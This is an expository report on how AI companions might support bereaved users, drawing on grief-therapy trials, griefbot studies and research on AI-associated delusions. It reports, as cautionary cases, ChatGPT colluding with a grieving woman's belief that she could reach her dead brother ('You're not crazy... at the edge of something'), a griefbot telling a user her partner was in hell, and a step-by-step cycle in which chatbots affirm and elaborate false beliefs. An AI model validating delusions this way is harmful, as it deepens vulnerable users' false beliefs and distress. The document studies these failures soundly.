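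Time away from grief is part of grieving. SAMHSA, the US government's mental health agency, calls it a misconception that people must fully confront every reminder of the dead, but warns that too much avoidance can lead to prolonged grief (*A Systems-Based Approach to Supporting Individuals Who Have Experienced Grief and Loss*, 2026). If a user wants to talk about football the evening after a funeral, the companion should talk about football. It should pay attention if a user has coped in only one way for weeks, whether by focusing on the loss or by taking time away from it.

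The other idea, continuing bonds, replaced an older assumption that mourners had to give up their ties to the dead. *Sensory and Quasi-Sensory Experiences of the Deceased in Bereavement* (Kamp, Steffen and colleagues, 2020) explains that keeping a relationship with the dead person is normal and can help. A companion can ask what the dead person would have thought of the new neighbors, or help the user write down that person's soup recipe. It doesn't need to steer the user toward "closure". SAMHSA describes grief as continuing indefinitely in a quieter form, as people come to expect the dead person's absence without losing their memories. A bond that depends on denying the death is less likely to help, which is one reason griefbots (chatbots that imitate a particular dead person) need separate treatment.

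### What grief therapy does

The best-supported treatment is prolonged grief therapy, which Shear and colleagues call complicated grief treatment, after an older name for the disorder. In their trial it took 16 weekly sessions:

1. In sessions 1–3, the therapist takes a history of the relationship and the death, explains how grief works and starts the patient on a daily record of it. The patient also begins to work toward personal goals and brings someone close to them to one session.
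2. In sessions 4–9, the patient goes back over the death in imagination and, in real life, approaches places or activities they have been avoiding. They also work with memories and pictures.
3. Session 10 reviews progress.
4. Sessions 11–16 include an imagined conversation with the dead person.

The therapy addresses both sides of the dual process model, since the patient pursues new goals from the first few weeks while also revisiting the most painful parts of the loss.

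Shear and colleagues randomly assigned 395 adults to the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo, with or without this therapy. After 20 weeks, 82.5% of those who had therapy and the placebo were much or very much improved, compared with 54.8% of those who had only the placebo. That is about one more person improving that much for every four treated. Adding citalopram to therapy barely changed the proportion who improved (83.7%), but it reduced depressive symptoms further.

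The group in which 54.8% improved received no specialized therapy, but these patients regularly saw a clinician who asked about their grief, explained it and encouraged them to resume normal activities. The trial can't show how much of their improvement came from this support and how much from the passing of time or the expectation that a pill would work.

Newer trials also suggest that good ordinary support can achieve a lot. Rosner, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Grief-Specific Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Present-Centered Therapy*, treated 212 patients in Germany. Half went back over the worst moment of the loss and examined their beliefs about it. The others had present-centered therapy, a supportive relationship in which they worked on daily problems caused by the loss. A year after patients entered the trial, grief had fallen by 1.64 standard deviations in the first group and 1.38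 in the second. Some of that improvement would have happened without treatment. The difference between the groups was small (0.28) and no longer statistically significant, though the first group had less depression.

This gap is much narrower than the one between the Feeling Safe program and befriending for persecutory delusions, so supportive conversation may help more in grief than in psychosis. But trained therapists delivered present-centered therapy over a fixed number of sessions and kept returning to practical problems. A companion that offers only sympathy, with no set end, resembles that therapy only loosely.

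Differences between treatments can also appear later. Psychiatric News' *CBT More Effective Than Mindfulness for Prolonged Grief Symptoms Over Time* (2024) reports a trial in which grief-focused CBT and mindfulness both reduced symptoms after 11 weeks, but CBT was more effective six months later. Bryant, who led the trial, notes that 15–25% of patients decline grief-focused CBT and that 17–50% may not respond. In *Treating prolonged grief disorder with CBT for insomnia*, de Lang, de Jong and colleagues (2026) write that the most effective treatments make a clinically relevant difference to only about half of patients.

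Therapy offers much less to people without prolonged grief disorder. NHS Scotland's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* (2025) concludes that psychological treatment is not effective for normal grief and recommends information and support groups instead. Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione (2026), in *Care of Bereaved Persons*, reviewed 169 trials and found moderately strong evidence for individual psychotherapy but only weak evidence for expert-led support groups. The evidence for self-help and peer support, the interventions in the review closest to an AI companion, was conflicting, negative or too limited to judge.

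### A widow who hears her husband

If a widow tells her AI companion that she heard her husband's voice in the hall last night, gentle disagreement usually isn't called for, although the previous section might seem to suggest it.

Kamp and colleagues report that between 47% and 82% of bereaved people in several studies had sensed the person who died in some way. The most common experience is a vague feeling of presence. Among 293 widowed people in one of these studies, 39% had felt their spouse's presence, 14% had seen them, 13% had heard them and 3% had felt their touch. *An evolutionary account of vigilance in grief* also describes mourners who mistake ordinary sounds for the dead person's footsteps on the stairs, and usually remember a moment later that the person is dead.

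Most people in Western studies find these experiences comforting. Kamp and colleagues describe two ways the experiences tend to differ from psychosis. The voice nearly always belongs to someone the hearer knew and says things that fit their shared life, such as a compliment on a new haircut, while voices in psychosis are more often anonymous. The mourner also still knows that the person is dead and that other people may not hear the voice. The comparison is tentative, however, because Kamp and colleagues knew of no study that had directly examined how these experiences relate to psychosis.

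They advise clinicians to welcome a bereaved person's account of hearing or sensing the person who died, let them tell it in detail, and ask what it meant to them. Many people keep quiet about these experiences for fear that others will think they're going mad, so learning how common they are can be a relief. A companion might reply, "A lot of people hear or sense their husband after he dies, and it doesn't usually mean anything is wrong. What was it like for you?" The companion should ask before calling the experience a comfort, since some people find it frightening and in some cultures it is something to avoid.

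If she asks whether it was really her husband, the companion can say that it has no way of knowing and that people understand these moments differently. This is rightly more permissive than the advice for delusions, because many religions include the belief that the dead can visit. But if she thinks her husband is speaking through the companion, it should tell her plainly that he isn't, because that belief is a false claim about software.

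The companion should no longer judge her experience harmless if she has a history of serious mental illness, is clearly coping less well, loses track of the fact that he is dead, or hears a voice that is hostile, persistent and distressing. Any of these is a reason to suggest a doctor soon, though the evidence that such a voice marks a psychotic form of grief comes from a single case. If the voice tells her to join him, she needs help that day.

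Even harmless experiences, such as hearing the dead person's voice, are a reason to ask how someone is doing. People who have them report more loneliness, anxiety and depression on average, and one study found more prolonged grief symptoms among them four years after the death. The experiences may comfort people in distress without causing that distress.

### One user over fourteen months

Maureen is an invented user. She is 66, and she used her AI companion mostly for crossword clues until her husband, Alan, died of a stroke at home.

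Two weeks into her grief, a user writes at three in the morning that the house is too quiet and that she keeps hearing his key in the door. The companion says it is sorry, tells her that hearing him is common and invites her to talk about him. It asks whether she has eaten today, whether she is sleeping and who is with her. She says her sister is staying until Sunday. Khanna and colleagues suggest regular times for going to bed and getting up, small meals even without an appetite, and one planned thing each day. One of these suggestions is enough for one night. Over the next week, the companion can mention that some people feel worse after a month or so, so that she won't think she is failing if it happens to her. It shouldn't take her through the five stages of grief, which many people wrongly believe they have to complete.

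She doesn't need a therapist yet, but if she writes "I just want to be with him", the companion should ask directly whether she is thinking about killing herself. A history of depression would also justify an early visit to her doctor, as it did for the teacher.

Five months after Alan's death, Maureen's sister has gone home, and Maureen writes to the companion every night after eleven. For most of the past month she has asked whether Alan would have lived if she had called the ambulance sooner. A kind answer was useful the first time, but by the thirtieth the answers have become part of the rumination. The companion could say, "We've come back to that phone call most nights this month, and I don't think another answer from me will settle it. What was the rest of today like?" It also asks what time she falls asleep, whom she has seen this week and whether she has been back to choir.

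Neither manual allows a diagnosis this early, but Boelen and Lenferink (2021) point out in *Prolonged grief disorder in DSM-5-TR* that severe grief in the first year predicts lasting grief. Therapy meant to prevent the disorder has mostly failed in trials. The companion can reasonably suggest a bereavement group, and also a visit to the doctor if she is barely managing. If she has lost interest in everything and calls herself worthless, she should see the doctor now, because she may be depressed, and depression can be treated before prolonged grief can be diagnosed.

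At nine months, Maureen still sleeps on the sofa because she can't go into the bedroom where Alan died. She has stopped seeing friends on Sundays, which used to be Alan's day, and says that talking to the companion is the best part of her day. The companion should try to help her change this pattern even though she is happy with their conversations. It can say that it is glad to keep her company, and ask what she'd be doing on Sundays if they were easier. It can then help her plan something she already wants to do, such as lunch with her sister. It shouldn't tell her to go into the bedroom, which is better done with a therapist who can prepare her and be there to help if it goes badly.

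At this point, the companion should suggest an appointment and mention prolonged grief by name, without telling her that she has it. She can ask for help now whichever manual her clinician uses, but the manual affects when she could be diagnosed. NHS Scotland uses ICD-11, so a clinician in Glasgow could diagnose her now, while one using DSM-5-TR would have to wait another three months.

At fourteen months, the companion should first find out whether this is a bad week or a typical one. SAMHSA notes that grief often surges around particular dates, even long after someone has accepted a loss. If Maureen was doing well until her wedding anniversary on Tuesday, she needs company and perhaps a conversation about the wedding. If nearly every day of the past month has been as hard as the early ones, and she still can't sleep in her bed or face her friends, the companion should be direct: "From what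 you've told me, most days are still as hard as they were at the start. There's a therapy for this kind of grief. Shall we work out what to say to your doctor?"

The companion should also tell her that the therapy would probably involve talking about the night Alan died, which is hard, and that it helps many people but not everyone. If she says no, the companion can accept that and ask again in a few weeks. Her sleep is worth raising with the doctor separately. De Lang and colleagues suspect that insomnia helps keep prolonged grief going and are testing whether treating insomnia relieves the grief.

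Most people in Maureen's position will never need that conversation. By fourteen months, they may still miss their husbands badly on some evenings but have returned to activities like choir.

### Too much alarm and too much comfort

A companion can fail Maureen by treating her grief as an emergency. If it answers "I can't stop crying" with a crisis line number in the second week, it implies that something is wrong with her when nothing is, and she may not mention the next problem, which could be serious. Well-meant gestures can also do harm. *Prolonged grief disorder in end-of-life care* (Gelmez, Licht-Handler and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which relatives who received a condolence letter two weeks after a death had more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress, and no less grief. A companion's unprompted messages could be harmful too.

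The opposite failure is to comfort her every night while she withdraws from the rest of her life. Many therapists think avoidance and unhelpful beliefs about the loss prolong grief, and a companion that is always available makes it easier to avoid friends, the bedroom and the silence. This danger is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In the German trial, supportive conversation accompanied a large improvement, so comfort probably becomes a problem only when it replaces everything else. At that point, grief starts to overlap with dependence.

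A companion is more likely to err by raising alarm in the first weeks, when almost everyone is grieving normally, and by offering only comfort after six months. An unnecessary doctor's appointment at nine months would take an hour of Maureen's time, while failing to suggest a necessary one could prolong her suffering by years. In *Latent trajectories of DSM-5-TR-based Prolonged Grief Disorder*, Pociunaite, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) found a significant minority whose severe grief had not eased within five years. It therefore makes sense for a companion to suggest a doctor fairly readily as the months pass, and to save the crisis response for actual danger.

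### What researchers have measured about AI

Very little of this advice comes from research on AI companions. *Bereavement support with the use of artificial intelligence* (2025) searched for publications from 2014 to 2024 and found 12. Six discussed chatbots and recreations of the dead in general or philosophical terms, and one modeled a fictitious population. Only five used data from real bereaved people, and none tested whether talking to a chatbot eased anyone's grief.

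Most of them predicted something instead. One team trained a model to detect prolonged grief disorder through a website. It was 93.3% accurate, but a program that never diagnosed the disorder would be about 95% accurate in a population where 5% of people had it. The model's area under the curve, 0.77, is more informative. It means that the model would rank a random person with the disorder above a random person without it 77% of the time. That might be good enough to justify suggesting that someone see a doctor, but not to diagnose them.

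Another team used machine learning to choose between two grief therapies for veterans. The team estimated that the veterans' average score on a grief questionnaire would be about 13 (with an uncertainty range of 1 to 25) if the algorithm chose each person's therapy, compared with 32 or 34 if everyone had the same one. People would still deliver the therapy.

The guidance behind Maureen's example was written for doctors, counselors and other human helpers, who can see a patient's face and call a colleague, so applying it to an AI companion is an extrapolation. Some of it probably transfers well, such as asking about sleep or explaining that hearing the dead is common, because the information is the same whoever gives it. It is much less clear that sympathy from a chatbot has the same effect as sympathy from a person, or that a user will act on a chatbot's suggestion to see a doctor.

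The closest evidence comes from online grief therapy, in which patients typically complete about ten writing assignments over five to seven weeks. The results are good, but NHS Scotland considers individual feedback from a trained therapist essential to achieving them. However, it cites one recent trial in which a self-guided program for people at risk of prolonged grief greatly reduced symptoms compared with a waiting list. Other researchers have not yet replicated that result, and the program was based on cognitive behavioral therapy, whereas most AI companions only continue the conversation.

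## Simulating the dead: when a companion speaks as the person who died

Some bereaved users want their companion to speak as the person they lost. One night Maureen might ask hers to be Alan for a few minutes. A language model can easily write new messages in Alan's style from some of his old texts, or just from a description of how he talked, and some products add a copy of the dead person's voice.

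Several companies sell griefbots, but a mourner can also use a general assistant. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulation of a dead person for at least a month, and 20 of them had used a general assistant such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Developers say that millions of people now use griefbots, according to a Nature article quoted in The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife*. Developers have an interest in a big number, but the true figure would be hard to count because any companion that will play a character can become a griefbot.

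### What the user is asking for

A request to "talk to Alan" could mean several things, and they imply different beliefs.

| Request | What Maureen might write | What she probably believes |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about him | "Alan would have hated these curtains." | He is dead, and she is remembering him. |
| Writing him a letter | "Help me tell him about the garden." | He is dead and won't write back. |
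| A brief role-play | "Be Alan for five minutes so I can say sorry." | She is talking to software and pretending. |
| A lasting griefbot | "Be Alan every night from now on." | Usually the same, but the pretense has no end, and her belief may shift. |
| Actual contact | "Alan, if you're in there, give me a sign." | He can, or might, answer through the software. |

A religious user may hope that her husband can somehow read the letter. That hope isn't a delusion and involves no false claim about the companion.

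How a user addresses a simulation is a poor guide to what she believes it is. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, gave 16 bereaved people about 20 minutes with each of two griefbots. One spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them in the third person, like a family archivist. Several participants called the archivist "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself. One participant said "you" to the chatbot throughout without thinking of it as a person.

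*Communing with the Dead Online* (Krueger and Osler, 2022) argues that chatbots may help some people grieve, and compares talking to one with a game of make-believe. Early users often describe it that way. Joshua Barbeau, who simulated his dead fiancée with a service called Project December, said afterward, "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica." But *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can stop treating it as make-believe. Rebecca Nolan was building a bot of her late father when she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her hoped that if the bot worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother too.

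What the user expects the simulation to know or do is a more useful sign of whether they believe they are in contact with the dead. If a simulation of her late husband, Alan, mentions a spare key under the rosebush, a widow who believes she is talking to him may go out and dig for it, while one who is pretending will smile or wince.

### The woman who looked for her brother in ChatGPT

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, Ms. A, who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, even though she understood well how language models work. She had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant for depression and anxiety and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder.

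A woman began using GPT-4o three years after her brother, a software engineer, died. She was 36 hours short of sleep after an on-call shift, and she used it partly for mundane tasks and partly to find out whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing it for information about him. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes one of her prompts: "Use magical realism energy to unlock what I'm supposed to find."

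ChatGPT was right in some of its replies, telling her that no chatbot could take her brother's place and ruling out a "full consciousness download". But she wanted to know whether he had left something smaller behind, and those replies didn't exclude that.

Other replies encouraged her. ChatGPT produced a long list of "digital footprints" from her brother's time online. An ordinary mourner might treasure such a list, but someone hunting for a hidden message sees it as a set of clues. ChatGPT also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she could use them to build an AI that sounded like him. This was roughly true, since griefbots exist. But she had asked about contact, and a bot she built would not be a self that he had left for her to find.

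As her conviction grew, the chatbot wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." It added that a door was waiting for her to knock "in the right rhythm". This is collusion because the chatbot treated the hidden brother as real and told her to keep trying. In OpenAI's later sample reply for delusional users, the chatbot also reassures the user about being "crazy", but only after denying the belief.

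ChatGPT could have replied better at several points. When she first asked about an AI version, it could have said, "I have nothing from your brother, and I don't know of any reason to think he left an AI version of himself. Would you like to tell me about him?" The "magical realism" prompt was harder to interpret because it mixed a request for fiction with a claim about reality. Magical realism is a literary style, so a model might reasonably take the prompt as a request for a story. But ChatGPT should have asked about the words "what I'm supposed to find": "I could write a story about finding him, but it would only be a story. What makes you feel you're supposed to find something? And when did you last sleep?"

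When ChatGPT wrote about the door, it should instead have taken back its earlier hints, said it had found no trace of a hidden digital self, and encouraged her to stop for the night and call someone she trusted. That might not have worked. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast, convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotic drugs. Her delusions resolved, and she went home after seven days.

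Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her earlier medications. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and asked it for therapy. OpenAI had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she slept little while traveling by air and again believed that she was communicating with her brother. She also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three days in the hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

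Pierre and colleagues offer two readings. One is that the chatbot may have been more coincidental than causal. Ms. A had a mood disorder, a stimulant prescription, severe sleep loss and, by her own account, a long-standing tendency toward magical thinking. People have always incorporated current technology into their delusions, and her second episode developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. The other is that the chatbot may have helped create the delusion. A television doesn't reply to people who become delusional about it, but in Ms. A's logs, ChatGPT elaborated on the idea with her. The researchers are firm on the narrower point that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role".

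Pierre told Live Science that the woman's idea of communicating with her brother arose only during the night of heavy use and had "no precursor". The published case doesn't fully match this account, since she was already looking for an AI version of him before that night. Her curiosity may have turned into conviction during the night.

The relapse shows that she could become delusional without an agreeable chatbot, but the first chatbot may still have contributed. Lost sleep and the stimulant were present both times and may well have been enough to make her ill. But the belief about her brother had formed in the earlier conversations, and an old delusion can return without anyone encouraging it. The claim that the newer model had improved also rests on her own impression. Plausibly, her physical state made her vulnerable to psychosis, while ChatGPT influenced what the psychosis was about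 and perhaps how fast it grew. One case can't establish that. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Sarma, who co-wrote the case report, compares heavy chatbot use to the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic, which are a symptom of the mania rather than a cause.

### The case for simulation

Ms. A never asked for a role-play, so her case is weak evidence against griefbots for people who know what they are using. Hatherley and colleagues make the best case in favor, which runs roughly as follows:

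1. Continuing a bond with the dead is normal and can help people grieve.
2. Therapists already use imagined conversations with the dead, and these help some patients.
3. A griefbot extends such conversations by giving the imagined person an outside voice.
4. Griefbots could therefore help in grief therapy.

People imagined conversations with the dead long before chatbots. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a Character.AI user defends bots that simulate the dead by comparing them to talking at a grave and imagining the answer.

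In the "empty chair" exercise, the patient speaks to the dead person as if they were sitting in the room, then takes their place and answers for them. Some studies have found that this reduces symptoms of prolonged grief. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that a therapist might start with a letter, move on to the empty chair and later bring in a griefbot, then phase it out as a way of saying goodbye. Making the bot could also help, as drawing a portrait does in art therapy, because the patient has to decide how they want to remember the person.

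They limit their argument to griefbot use that a professional recommends or oversees, and they don't claim that griefbots are ready for clinical use. Their example is Eric, whose mother has died of cancer. If his therapist suggests that he talk to a simulation of her for a week and bring a journal of his reactions to the next session, that counts as therapeutic use. If he makes the same bot on his own and finds it comforting, it may do him good, but it falls outside the argument. Most people who use AI companions also do so without a professional's involvement.

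The weak step in the argument is the one from the empty chair to the griefbot. The empty chair exercise helps patients examine their own thoughts in a structured way because they supply every word, whereas a model generates what a griefbot says. Christi Angel, a practicing Christian, was badly distressed when a simulation of her dead partner told her he was "in hell".

Kind inventions may be harder to deal with because users have less reason to question them. One woman in Li and Lan's study showed an old photo to a simulation of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy and that, as a girl, she had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck instead of wearing it herself, as she'd been told to. The woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had made it up. If a simulation of Alan told Maureen that an earlier ambulance wouldn't have saved him, she might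 find it more convincing than the same words from her companion, though neither would have any medical basis.

Griefbots don't have to make up what the dead person says. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes Dadbot, which James Vlahos built with his dying father from about twelve hours of interviews. It used stories, jokes and songs that Vlahos had organized into scripted branches, along with edited recordings. A bot that answers everything smoothly hides the gaps in its record. Dadbot sometimes failed to answer, and Shi and DiFranzo suggest that this clumsiness made it easier to see where the record ended.

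The empty-chair exercise also ends with the session. In prolonged grief therapy, patients have the imagined conversation only after they have gone back over the death. A griefbot is available every night from the first. Undark's *Do ‘Griefbots’ Help Mourners Deal With Loss?* contrasts Seance AI, meant for short-term use, with You, Only Virtual, which promises that customers will "never have to say goodbye".

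Supervision by a therapist also matters. Practitioners advise against imagined conversations for patients with severe traumatic stress, symptoms of delusion, or religious convictions that rule out a purely symbolic conversation with the dead. A questionnaire at sign-up might not have excluded Ms. A, who had no history of psychosis, but a therapist who saw her after the second sleepless night would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

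A company that charges by the month earns more if the mourner keeps coming back. Hatherley and colleagues reply that drug companies have similar incentives and that medicine manages them through regulation. That's a fair answer for prescribed griefbots, but no clinician prescribes the consumer ones. Shi and DiFranzo read the public pages of 93 products, which included static memorial sites, pet memorials and tools for copying a voice or personality. Sixty-three used the language of comfort, healing or treatment, and 40 of those listed no explicit crisis resource. Some may offer one after sign-up, which Shi and DiFranzo couldn't check.

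The argument therefore supports a short, planned role-play with a clear purpose much better than a griefbot that a lonely person can talk to indefinitely. It also gives a companion a reason not to refuse every request to speak as the dead person. Hatherley and colleagues object to treating mourners as people who can't tell fiction from reality, and most of the users researchers interviewed clearly can tell the difference.

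### What griefbot users report

Most of what people said in these interviews was favorable. In Manning's study, participants generally found the first-person version more vivid, and one said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another preferred the third-person version because the first-person one was "almost too real". Participants cared more about tone than facts, and one man said the illusion was spoiled by a single greeting his stepfather would never have used. Several worried about coming to rely on the bot, though more often for other people than for themselves.

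The study's conditions were unusually safe. A researcher checked every GPT-4 reply before it appeared, and a second researcher stayed on camera. Ten of the 16 participants chose to simulate a grandparent, and none chose a partner or a child. Only two of the deaths had happened within the past year. The study therefore can't show how a recent widow would respond to an unchecked bot when alone. In Bucket List Community News, Brubaker, one of the researchers, compares these simulations to scrapbooks or letters to the dead. He says that nothing so far supports using them as a new form of therapy.

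Li and Lan's participants had used their bots for one month to two years. Many described relief. A woman who felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead said the simulation seemed to forgive her, although she knew it wasn't real. But users also corrected the bots to be more like the person they wanted. One admitted that she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. Another explained away the bot's memory lapses by reasoning that his uncle was old. Li and Lan recruited on social media where people discuss digital mourning and required a month of use, so the sample excludes anyone who tried a griefbot once and hated it.

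In an earlier study described by Undark, Xygkou, She and colleagues interviewed 10 people who used chatbots to cope with a death. Five talked to a simulation of the dead person, and the others talked to a character such as a friend. Most used the chatbots for less than a year, during the most intense phase of grief, and then stopped. This suggests many people can stop using a simulation without help, but we can't estimate from ten volunteers how many people can't.

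None of these studies measured whether anyone's grief eased, and newer research hasn't answered that question. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (2026) reviewed 30 articles, but their subjects ranged from online memorials to virtual reality. A trial listed in Tundra Space's *AI-Assisted Grief-Focused Guided Narrative Writing for Subclinical Prolonged Grief Disorder* measures symptoms and daily functioning. Researchers plan to assign 126 bereaved Chinese adolescents to guided writing with AI help, guided writing without it, or free writing, and to finish in May 2027. Even a good result would only support something like the letter to Alan, since nobody in the trial talks to a simulation of the dead.

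### Consent, time limits and retirement

*Artificial Continuing Bonds* (Manevich and Aluma, 2025) proposes a framework for using generative AI in grief care, based on ethical and regulatory oversight, better theory, empirical research and clinically informed practice. These are sensible priorities for the field, but they don't settle how a companion should respond when Maureen asks for Alan.

Some ethicists propose requiring consent from both the person simulated and the person who will talk to the simulation. Michael Bommer, who was dying of cancer, recorded 300 phrases and many stories for the company Eternos so that his family could talk to an AI version of him. His consent was clear, but his wife wasn't sure she would want to use it. A dying person's wishes shouldn't oblige anyone to keep a bot running, and the bot shouldn't send messages to relatives who haven't asked for them.

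Of the 53 products in Shi and DiFranzo's audit that concern dead people, 51 gave little or no clear information about who may authorize a simulation or how that authorization is verified, and 45 gave little or none about deleting the simulation or exporting its contents. The dead person's consent matters less for five minutes of role-play in a private chat, since Maureen could imitate Alan herself. It matters more if she uploads years of his messages, and still more if she shares the result. When synthetic videos of the Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang spread online in 2024, his father asked for the videos to be removed and said no one had consulted the family.

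Time limits are harder to justify as a fixed rule. *Never say goodbye*, an analysis of documentaries and griefbot services' websites, describes the assumptions about "normal" grief behind such products. A rule that every bot must end after six months would make such an assumption too. An agreed date for reviewing the simulation is better than an automatic deadline. Retiring a bot also needs some care because, as Tim Reinboth points out in Undark, mourners who want to stop using a griefbot may have to face a second death. A service that closes without notice could put all its users through this at once.

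### When to decline or end a simulation

Nobody has tested rules for this. The ones below combine the cautions that therapists already apply to imagined conversations with what went wrong for Ms. A. A companion should decline to speak as a dead person if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Does the user think that the dead person will really be answering, or seem unsure?
2. Has the user gone without sleep for a night or more, or begun to talk about hidden messages, signs or a mission?
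3. Is the user thinking about suicide or about joining the dead person?
4. Is the user a child?
5. Does the user want the simulation to settle a real question, such as what caused the death or whether to sell the house?

The last question still allows Maureen to apologize to a simulated Alan, just as she could to an empty chair. But if she asks whether the ambulance would have saved him, the companion should answer as itself and suggest that she ask a doctor who knows what happened.

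The companion can decline without ending the conversation. It can say, "I don't want to speak as Alan tonight, because I'm worried it would feel like he was really here. I'd like to hear about him, though." She can usually still talk about him or write a letter. If she is sleepless or suicidal, the companion should address that first.

If every answer is no, a brief role-play is reasonable. The companion should agree with her beforehand on what she wants to say and when they will stop. It should use only what she has told it about Alan, without making up memories or describing an afterlife. Afterward it should return to its own voice and ask how the role-play felt. A general companion shouldn't offer to be Alan every night, because there is too little evidence for a lasting griefbot and nobody is supervising the user.

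Some users will already have a simulation of the person who died. Running for a year doesn't in itself make a simulation harmful, and someone who sees friends, sleeps well and chats to a simulated grandfather on Sundays can continue. The companion should step out of character from time to time and ask, "Who does it feel like you've been talking to?" "You, doing Grandpa" and "It feels like him, but I know it isn't" are both good answers. If the user says "Him, I think", the companion should stop the simulation in its next reply. It should also suggest ending the simulation if the user keeps asking the same question, has started to give up sleep or other people for the bot, or can no longer tell the bot's inventions from real memories.

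How the companion should end the simulation depends on what the user believes. A user who knows the simulation is make-believe might like a planned farewell over two or three sessions, in which it says goodbye in the dead person's style. She should be able to keep her photos, recordings and original messages. If a user believes the contact is real, a goodbye from the simulated "Alan" would seem like one more message from him, so the companion has to end the simulation in its own voice: "I'm an AI. I wrote those messages, and Alan didn't send them. I'm sorry that I made it seem as if he had."

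The software should then delete from persistent memory the instruction to speak as Alan and keep a note that the role-play is over. If Maureen opens the app at two in the morning a week later and types "Alan?", the companion should reply as itself.

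## Delusion: how a chatbot comes to share a false belief and how it can stop

A griefbot usually begins when a user asks the companion to pretend to be someone who has died, and the companion can refer to that request later. AI-associated delusions seldom have such a clear beginning. Someone asks a chatbot about physics, a screenplay or a career change, and a few months later neither the user nor the chatbot questions a false idea. To help at that point, the companion has to contradict both the user and its own earlier replies.

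### Telling a delusion from an unusual idea

The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", as Tong, Gong and Yao note in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026). How strange a belief sounds matters less than whether anything could change the person's mind. Psychiatrists make an exception for beliefs that a person's culture or religion explains.

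| A user writes | Probably | A reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| "God wants me to forgive my father." | Religious belief | People in their own congregation find the message alarming. |
| "We might be living in a simulation." | Speculation | They have stopped wondering and started collecting proof. |
| "In chapter nine, the robot falls in love with her." | Fiction | They fear for the robot when the app closes. |
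| "I think I've found a pattern in the primes. Can you check it?" | An unusual idea they would give up | Every failed check becomes proof that the checker is biased. |

An overvalued idea falls between an ordinary belief and a delusion. It takes up much of someone's life, but the person can still sometimes doubt it. Mild delusional beliefs are fairly common in people who are well. The ones that need treatment differ in how firmly the person holds them, how much time they take up and how much distress they cause. A companion can ask about all three without debating whether the belief is true.

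Researchers who study chat logs have to use a looser definition, because a single message can show that an idea is implausible but not that the writer's belief in it is fixed. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) counted a message as delusional if the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible, and left out jokes, fiction and hypotheticals. Even with this definition, human raters agreed only moderately about users' messages (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A companion that has heard about the same idea for weeks can better judge whether the belief is fixed, because it can ask "What would change your mind?" and compare the answer with last month's.

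A harmless conversation can also turn into a delusional one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who began by having a chatbot write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. Probably no single message marked the change. A chatbot can easily ask every so often, "Are we still writing the story?", and a user who still is won't mind much.

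### Why researchers avoid "AI psychosis"

There are two reasons to prefer the term "AI-associated delusion" to "AI psychosis". It leaves the cause open, and "psychosis" is too broad. Psychosis usually includes hallucinations, disorganized thinking or a loss of motivation and feeling, but most of the reported cases involve delusions without these. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) choose "AI-associated delusions" for both reasons in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*.

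Not everyone agrees. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) keep the popular term "AI psychosis" as a provisional label but stress that it isn't a diagnosis. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis" because it links the symptoms to the technology that seems to have triggered them. They say they don't mean "induced" as a causal claim, but most readers will take it as one.

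Any medical term risks narrowing attention to illness, and *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that this narrow focus can hide milder changes in what people believe about minds and machines, such as those in online "spiral" communities that see a spiritual awakening in AI. Someone who wonders whether a chatbot is conscious is asking a question that philosophers also ask. A companion should answer it honestly and express concern only if the question is harming the user, for example by keeping them from sleeping.

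### The feedback loop, step by step

Olisaeloka and colleagues propose a cycle that closely matches what Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, heard from nine people who said they had been through one. It runs roughly like this:

1. The user asks for help with something practical. The chatbot is useful, so the user comes to trust it.
2. The conversation becomes personal or philosophical. The user mentions an idea they might not tell a friend, because the chatbot doesn't seem to judge.
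3. The chatbot treats the idea as reasonable and adds something, such as a name for it or a mechanism that sounds scientific.
4. The user now takes the addition as a fact and notices things that it seems to explain.
5. The user reports these observations, and the chatbot writes a reply that fits a conversation in which the idea is already settled.
6. Friends object, or the user stops telling them. The chatbot becomes the main place to check the belief, although it has already agreed with it.

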